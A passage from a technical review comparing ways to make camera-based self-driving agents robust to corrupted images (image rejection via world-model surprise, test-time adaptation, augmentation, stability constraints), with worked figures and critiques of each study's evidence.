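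These conditions favoured rejection. At least one input always stayed undamaged, and Zollicoffer and colleagues list four bird's-eye views among the seven inputs. The simulator draws such views from its own data, whereas a real car with failed cameras has no perfect map to use instead. Choosing the lowest surprise may also favour inputs that contain little information. A collision sensor that reads zero is rarely surprising, but it doesn't show where the road goes, though the method lets an engineer mark some inputs as required.

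### Rejection with a single image

An agent with one camera can't switch to another input. For this case, the team replaced surprise with a simpler score, the average reconstruction error over the N pixel values:

M(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

The world model produces the reconstruction x̂ without using its memory of earlier frames. The agent then handles each image as follows:

1. If M is below a threshold, the agent uses the image as usual.
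2. If M is too high, the model reconstructs the image again, this time with its memory, and tests the cleaned version. If that passes, the agent uses it.
3. If the cleaned version also fails, the agent ignores the image and acts on the latent state that the model predicted.
4. When an acceptable image arrives, the agent realigns its memory with it.

The team set the threshold at five standard deviations from the average error in normal driving. Because M averages over the whole image, it responds mainly to widespread damage. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 can add about 0.08 to the average error, while an unfamiliar object that covers 1 per cent of the image, with every pixel wrong by 0.5, adds only 0.005. The agent is therefore unlikely to reject an image just because a pedestrian appears, but it also gets no warning if the model fails to represent a mattress in the lane.

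The main test used a four-lane road in CARLA. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared rejection with plain DreamerV3, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood) and the Hybrid RSSM, which learns to recover the latent state from partly masked images. They tested 192 settings, varying the type of corruption, its intensity and the share of frames affected. Rejection scored highest for every type of corruption and was the only method whose scores didn't become negative as the noise increased.

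Raising the share of corrupted frames did more harm than raising the intensity of the corruption. This makes sense for agents with a memory, which can tolerate a few bad frames if good ones arrive in between. The comparison depends on the ranges chosen for each, though, because intensity and share have no common unit.

### Camera image or map?

The single-image test may be a poor guide to how latent filters cope with camera images, because the paper doesn't name the sensor that supplied the agents' images. The paper illustrates the corruptions on a bird's-eye view and takes some of its settings from CarDreamer, a driving platform built on CARLA. *VLM-SAFE*, which used CarDreamer's default settings, gave its agent a bird's-eye image. According to CarDreamer's *Tasks and Configurations*, such an image can show the road, the route and other vehicles, all drawn from simulator data.

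If the agents did receive this view, the "glare" whitened a map rather than a photograph. A map has no clouds or billboards, so a filter that learns to discard them would have almost nothing to remove. This test would therefore not have measured the Hybrid RSSM's main strength in its earlier tests, which was coping with distracting backgrounds. The single-image comparison also lacks an agent trained on noisy images, although the test with several inputs had one.

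The choice of rejection score matters a great deal. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried KL surprise on single images, and a classifier trained on 200,000 images to recognise Gaussian noise. The table gives average scores on the four-lane road with 75 per cent of frames corrupted.

| Rejection based on | Gaussian noise | Colour fringes | Jitter | Glare | Blocked areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
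| KL surprise | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |
| Classifier trained on Gaussian noise | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |

The classifier did much better than surprise on the noise it was trained on and on blocked areas, but failed badly on the other three types of damage. Surprise needs no examples of noise, and its scores stayed positive in every column, though their spread was always larger than their average. The results support using a general measure of abnormality when the type of damage is unknown, although it scores lower when the type is known.

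### How long can a policy drive blind?

An agent that rejects an image has only the model's prediction to act on. The agent learned its policy from imagined sequences of 15 steps. At CarDreamer's default step of 0.1 seconds, each sequence lasts 1.5 seconds, during which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 15 metres. If the agent rejects images for more than 15 steps in a row, its policy is acting on longer chains of prediction than those used in training.

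Predictions can become dangerous much sooner. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared just after the last good image, while the world model predicts that it will hold its speed. After t seconds, the real distance to that car is ½ × 6 × t² metres shorter than the predicted distance. The error is 0.5 metres after 0.4 seconds, 1.9 metres after 0.8 seconds and 6.8 metres after 1.5 seconds. A car or pedestrian that first comes into view after the last good image may be missing from the prediction.

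The CARLA test probably contained mostly short runs of corrupted frames. If the corrupted frames fell at random, the average run would last 0.4 seconds when 75 per cent of frames were corrupted, and about one run in 75 would outlast the 1.5-second horizon. When 87.5 per cent were corrupted, the average run would last 0.8 seconds, and about one in seven would outlast the horizon. Mud on the lens can last for an entire journey, and no prediction from the last clean image will remain useful for that long.

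Rejection is therefore most useful for keeping the car under control until it can stop. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested an agent on an unfamiliar event, of the kind a crash or blocked road might cause. Without a response to the event, the agent failed every time. When they required a response such as pulling over, it failed 63 per cent of the time, because the strange images still disrupted the latent state. Adding rejection reduced the failure rate to 8 per cent. The experiment supplied the decision to pull over, so the policy did not have to recognise the need for it.

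### Adapting the network during the drive

Rejection is a poor answer to fog that lasts for an hour, but a network could in principle adjust to it. Fang and colleagues developed a method for this called P²-TTA, where TTA stands for test-time adaptation: small updates to a trained network during use, made without labels. The method changes only a scale γ and a shift β in some of the planner's normalisation layers:

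output = γ · (input − mean) / standard deviation + β

The method updates about 30,000 of UniAD's 132 million parameters. The paper reports an average share of 0.11 per cent across six planners, but its parameter counts give about 0.011 per cent. Its table of ratios appears to use parts per thousand.

After each frame, the method tries to reduce the sum of two losses:

loss = average of [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] + ‖planned position − observed position‖²

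The first loss is the entropy of the planner's perception outputs, such as the probability q that an object is present. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when q is 0.5, and falls to 0.33 when q is 0.9 or 0.1. The second loss compares the car's current position with the position an earlier plan gave for the same moment.

Reducing entropy makes the planner more confident, but not necessarily more accurate. If fog lowers the predicted probability of a real car to 0.4, an update can reduce the entropy by pushing that probability towards zero. The position loss and two limits on the updates offer some protection against this. Each parameter has to stay within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values, and the method cancels any update that doesn't reduce the position loss.

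#### How much adaptation recovers

Fang and colleagues report the recovery rate, which is the share of the damage that adaptation undoes:

recovery rate = (noisy error − adapted error) / (noisy error − clean error)

UniAD's path error on nuScenes was 0.94 metres on clean images, 1.38 under severity-5 Gaussian noise and 1.25 after adaptation. Adaptation therefore removed 0.13 of the 0.44 metres of error that the noise had added, a recovery rate of 29.5 per cent. The collision rate fell from 0.95 per cent under noise to 0.72 per cent after adaptation, a recovery rate of 34.8 per cent, but was still about two and a half times the clean rate of 0.29 per cent.

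Across six planners, mean recovery was 36.4 per cent for path error and 30.0 per cent for collisions. The path-error mean depends heavily on CoIRL-AD, which recovered 94.8 per cent because noise had moved its path by only about 2 centimetres. Without CoIRL-AD, the mean is 24.7 per cent. Mean path-error recovery was 57.6 per cent for fog and between 22 and 26 per cent for snow, brightness, and blur combined with position errors.

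All seven planners improved on NAVSIM, with a mean recovery of 9.3 per cent, but the absolute gains were only 0.2 to 0.8 points out of 100. Each NAVSIM test allowed a single update, which may explain part of the difference from nuScenes.

The full method's average results were all at least as good as those without adaptation, though a few collision rates didn't improve. Incomplete versions sometimes made results worse. Using the position loss without the entropy loss improved UniAD's path but raised its collision rate from 0.95 to 0.99 per cent. Removing the rule that cancels bad updates raised it to 0.96 per cent. During one stretch of five frames, SparseDrive's recovery rate was −27.5 per cent without the safeguards and 25.8 per cent with them.

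P²-TTA also beat five versions of earlier adaptation methods on UniAD. It was clearly better on path error, where the next best method recovered 15.8 per cent. The next best collision rate was 0.73 per cent, compared with 0.72 for P²-TTA, a difference of less than one plan in the whole validation set.

#### Will the gains survive when the planner drives?

In the nuScenes test, the method has help that it may not have on the road. The observed positions come from a human driver, so the planner can use an expert's recent path through the same scene, although it doesn't receive future positions.

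Lasting errors matter most in a closed loop, but the position loss can miss them. When the planner controls the car, the observed positions result from its own plans. If those plans drift steadily towards the kerb and the car follows them, the planned and observed positions agree, so the position loss is close to zero even though the driving is getting worse.

Fang and colleagues illustrate closed-loop driving with one UniAD drive on Bench2Drive. With corrupted images, the unadapted planner sideswiped a car that cut in front of it, while the adapted one completed the route without a collision. This is encouraging, but a single drive is weak evidence because a slight difference in timing can decide whether two cars collide.

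On a data-centre graphics card, adaptation took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame, ranging from 8 for CoIRL-AD to 47 for UniAD. It would probably be slower on a car's computer. The nuScenes test reset the parameters after every scene, about every 20 seconds, so it doesn't show whether errors build up over a long drive.

### Training on perturbed images

The simplest remedy is to add perturbed images to the training data. For their tests on a real car, Lambertenghi and colleagues made one altered copy of each training image, with a random perturbation at a random severity. Adding these copies to the clean images roughly doubled the data. They then fine-tuned the steering network without changing its design.

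The original and fine-tuned networks each drove the route three times in each condition. The table gives the number of completed drives and the average distance from the reference path. For bad conditions, the average covers only the part of the route that both networks completed.

| Condition | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3, 1.18 m | 3 of 3, 1.02 m |
| Wet road | 1 of 3, 1.84 m | 3 of 3, 1.21 m |
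| Mud on windscreen | 0 of 3, 1.78 m | 3 of 3, 1.34 m |
| Low sun | 0 of 3, 2.08 m | 3 of 3, 1.12 m |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3, 1.74 m | 3 of 3, 1.47 m |

The difference between the original and fine-tuned networks was clearest in low sun. Every drive with the original network ended in a collision, two of them after only about 14 per cent of the route. The fine-tuned network finished all three of its drives and stayed almost as close to its path as in normal conditions. The team alternated between the networks, so a change in the weather is less likely to explain the difference.

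The gains carried over from synthetic effects to real ones, which is more than most tests of latent filters have shown. This doesn't establish that the network can cope with any new perturbation, because three of the four bad conditions had fairly close counterparts in the synthetic training set, which included sun glare, rain, raindrops and splatter. The wet road is the best test of a new condition, because no synthetic effect specifically reproduced a wet surface.

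Training on one kind of noise seems to carry over much less well. In the CARLA tests with several inputs, the agent trained on Gaussian noise still got noticeably worse as more inputs failed. The classifier trained on the same noise did more harm than good under glare. Variety probably makes the difference, and the real-car study used about 40 effects.

The study covered only a single street at a fixed low speed. It also didn't test how much of the fine-tuned network's advantage came from additional training. Some of it may have, since the network was slightly better in normal conditions too. Comparing it with a copy fine-tuned for equally long on clean images would have settled this. Still, a difference of 12 completed drives to one is too large to be due to chance on this route.

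Augmentation does not slow down each decision. Engineers can combine it with a filter or apply the same idea to the latent state, as Zelezetsky and colleagues did with noise. Its main weakness is that engineers must choose the perturbations in advance.

### Constraining the steering

Another approach accepts that the image will sometimes be poor and tries to stop the resulting errors from growing. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies*, trained a network to estimate the car's state from images, including its offset d from the lane centre and its heading error μ. A final layer then solves a small optimisation problem to find steering and acceleration that satisfy:

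dV/dt + εV ≤ 0

V = (d + k₁·ḋ)² + c₁·(μ + k₂·μ̇)²

The dots mark rates of change. V is a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the car is from its desired state. The constraint sets a minimum rate at which V must shrink. With ε = 1 per second, at most 37 per cent of V remains after one second.

The network sets k₁, k₂ and c₁ from the image. These weights are the "stability attention" of the title, and they determine which error the car corrects first. The trained policy mainly steered back towards the lane centre when the car was far from it, and mainly aligned the car with the road when it was near. Attention in a transformer is different because it weights parts of the input.

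The mathematical guarantee applies to the state that the controller receives. If glare makes the network estimate that the car is 40 centimetres further right than it is, the controller will steadily steer the car to a line 40 centimetres too far to the left. The proof also needs to account for how the image changes over time, but the implementation treats the image as constant within each step.

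In 100 VISTA episodes, the policy's average deviation from the lane centre was 62 per cent smaller than that of an ordinary end-to-end policy, and a third smaller than that of a policy whose constraint had fixed weights. Using the exact state instead of images reduced the deviation by a further 61 per cent. Most of the remaining error therefore came from mistakes in reading the image, which the constraint can't correct.

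#### The low-sun trials

Wang and colleagues also tested the policy on a full-size Lexus in three trials at different times of day. The policy stayed closer to the lane centre than the ordinary policy and needed fewer human interventions. But both policies failed more often at one sharp bend, where direct sunlight and reflections from snow badly corrupted the image. Most interventions came in the trials between three and four in the afternoon, when the sun was most likely to shine straight into the camera.

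A second technique helped in these trials. The network estimated its uncertainty about the car's state, sampled several possible states and solved the control problem for each. The car used the control on which the solutions most agreed. In the trials most affected by sunlight, the average deviation was 0.84 metres with this technique and 1.29 metres without it.

Both of those figures come from policies with the stability constraint, so the 35 per cent improvement is evidence for taking uncertainty into account rather than for the constraint itself. It also suggests that latent filters could pass on a measure of uncertainty with their estimates. A filter that outputs only a single estimate gives the policy no indication that glare from the sun has made the camera image unreliable.

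### The remedies side by side

The table includes two kinds of latent filter, as well as the pretrained vision features that did well in VISTA.

| Remedy | Needed for training | Best suited to | Cost while driving | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on a map | Exact maps from a simulator | Changes that leave the mapped objects visible | A small extra network | SEM2 kept its return in simulated rain with camera noise |
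| Filter trained on rewards and dynamics | Rewards, but no labels | New backgrounds | Usually little | Simulated robots in front of unfamiliar videos |
| Rejecting images | A world model and normal images | Short bursts of damage across the image | One or two extra reconstructions per frame | Zollicoffer and colleagues: best scores on a four-lane CARLA road |
| Test-time adaptation | Only the trained planner | Changes that last for many frames | 8 to 47 ms per frame | Fang and colleagues: about 30 per cent of added collisions recovered on nuScenes |
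| Training on perturbed images | A varied set of perturbations | Effects similar to those in training | None | Lambertenghi and colleagues: 12 of 12 real drives completed |
| Stability constraint | Exact lane position and heading | Overshooting and jerky steering | About 32 ms per decision, against 2 ms without it | Wang and colleagues: fewer interventions on a real car |
| Pretrained features | A large frozen vision model | New places, seasons and light | About 40 ms to over 2 s per decision | 84 to 89 per cent success in unfamiliar VISTA scenes |

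The remedies can't be ranked by the last column, because the tests used different policies, images and measures of success. Steering at 20 km/h with a small network is easier than driving in city traffic with UniAD, and route completion can't be compared with the share of path error recovered.

The most important missing comparison is between a latent filter and training on varied perturbed images, with both tested in weather or noise that was absent from their training. SEM2's test had no agent trained on altered images, Khanzada and Kwon changed only the town between training and testing, and the highway studies don't seem to have excluded any weather condition from training.

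Rejection and the Hybrid RSSM have yet to be compared in a test where both clearly receive camera images with realistic backgrounds. Test-time adaptation and latent filters don't seem to have been compared in any driving test. Nearly all the filters are used in reinforcement learning agents, while Fang and colleagues adapted planners trained mostly by imitation. Filters also haven't been compared with frozen pretrained features on the same driving task.

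A fair test would give every remedy the same base policy, camera and training drives, and would include some perturbations that were left out of training for all of them. It would also test combinations of remedies, since they act at different points. For example, augmentation could help train a filter to ignore irrelevant changes in the image, while rejection handled frames with no useful information left.
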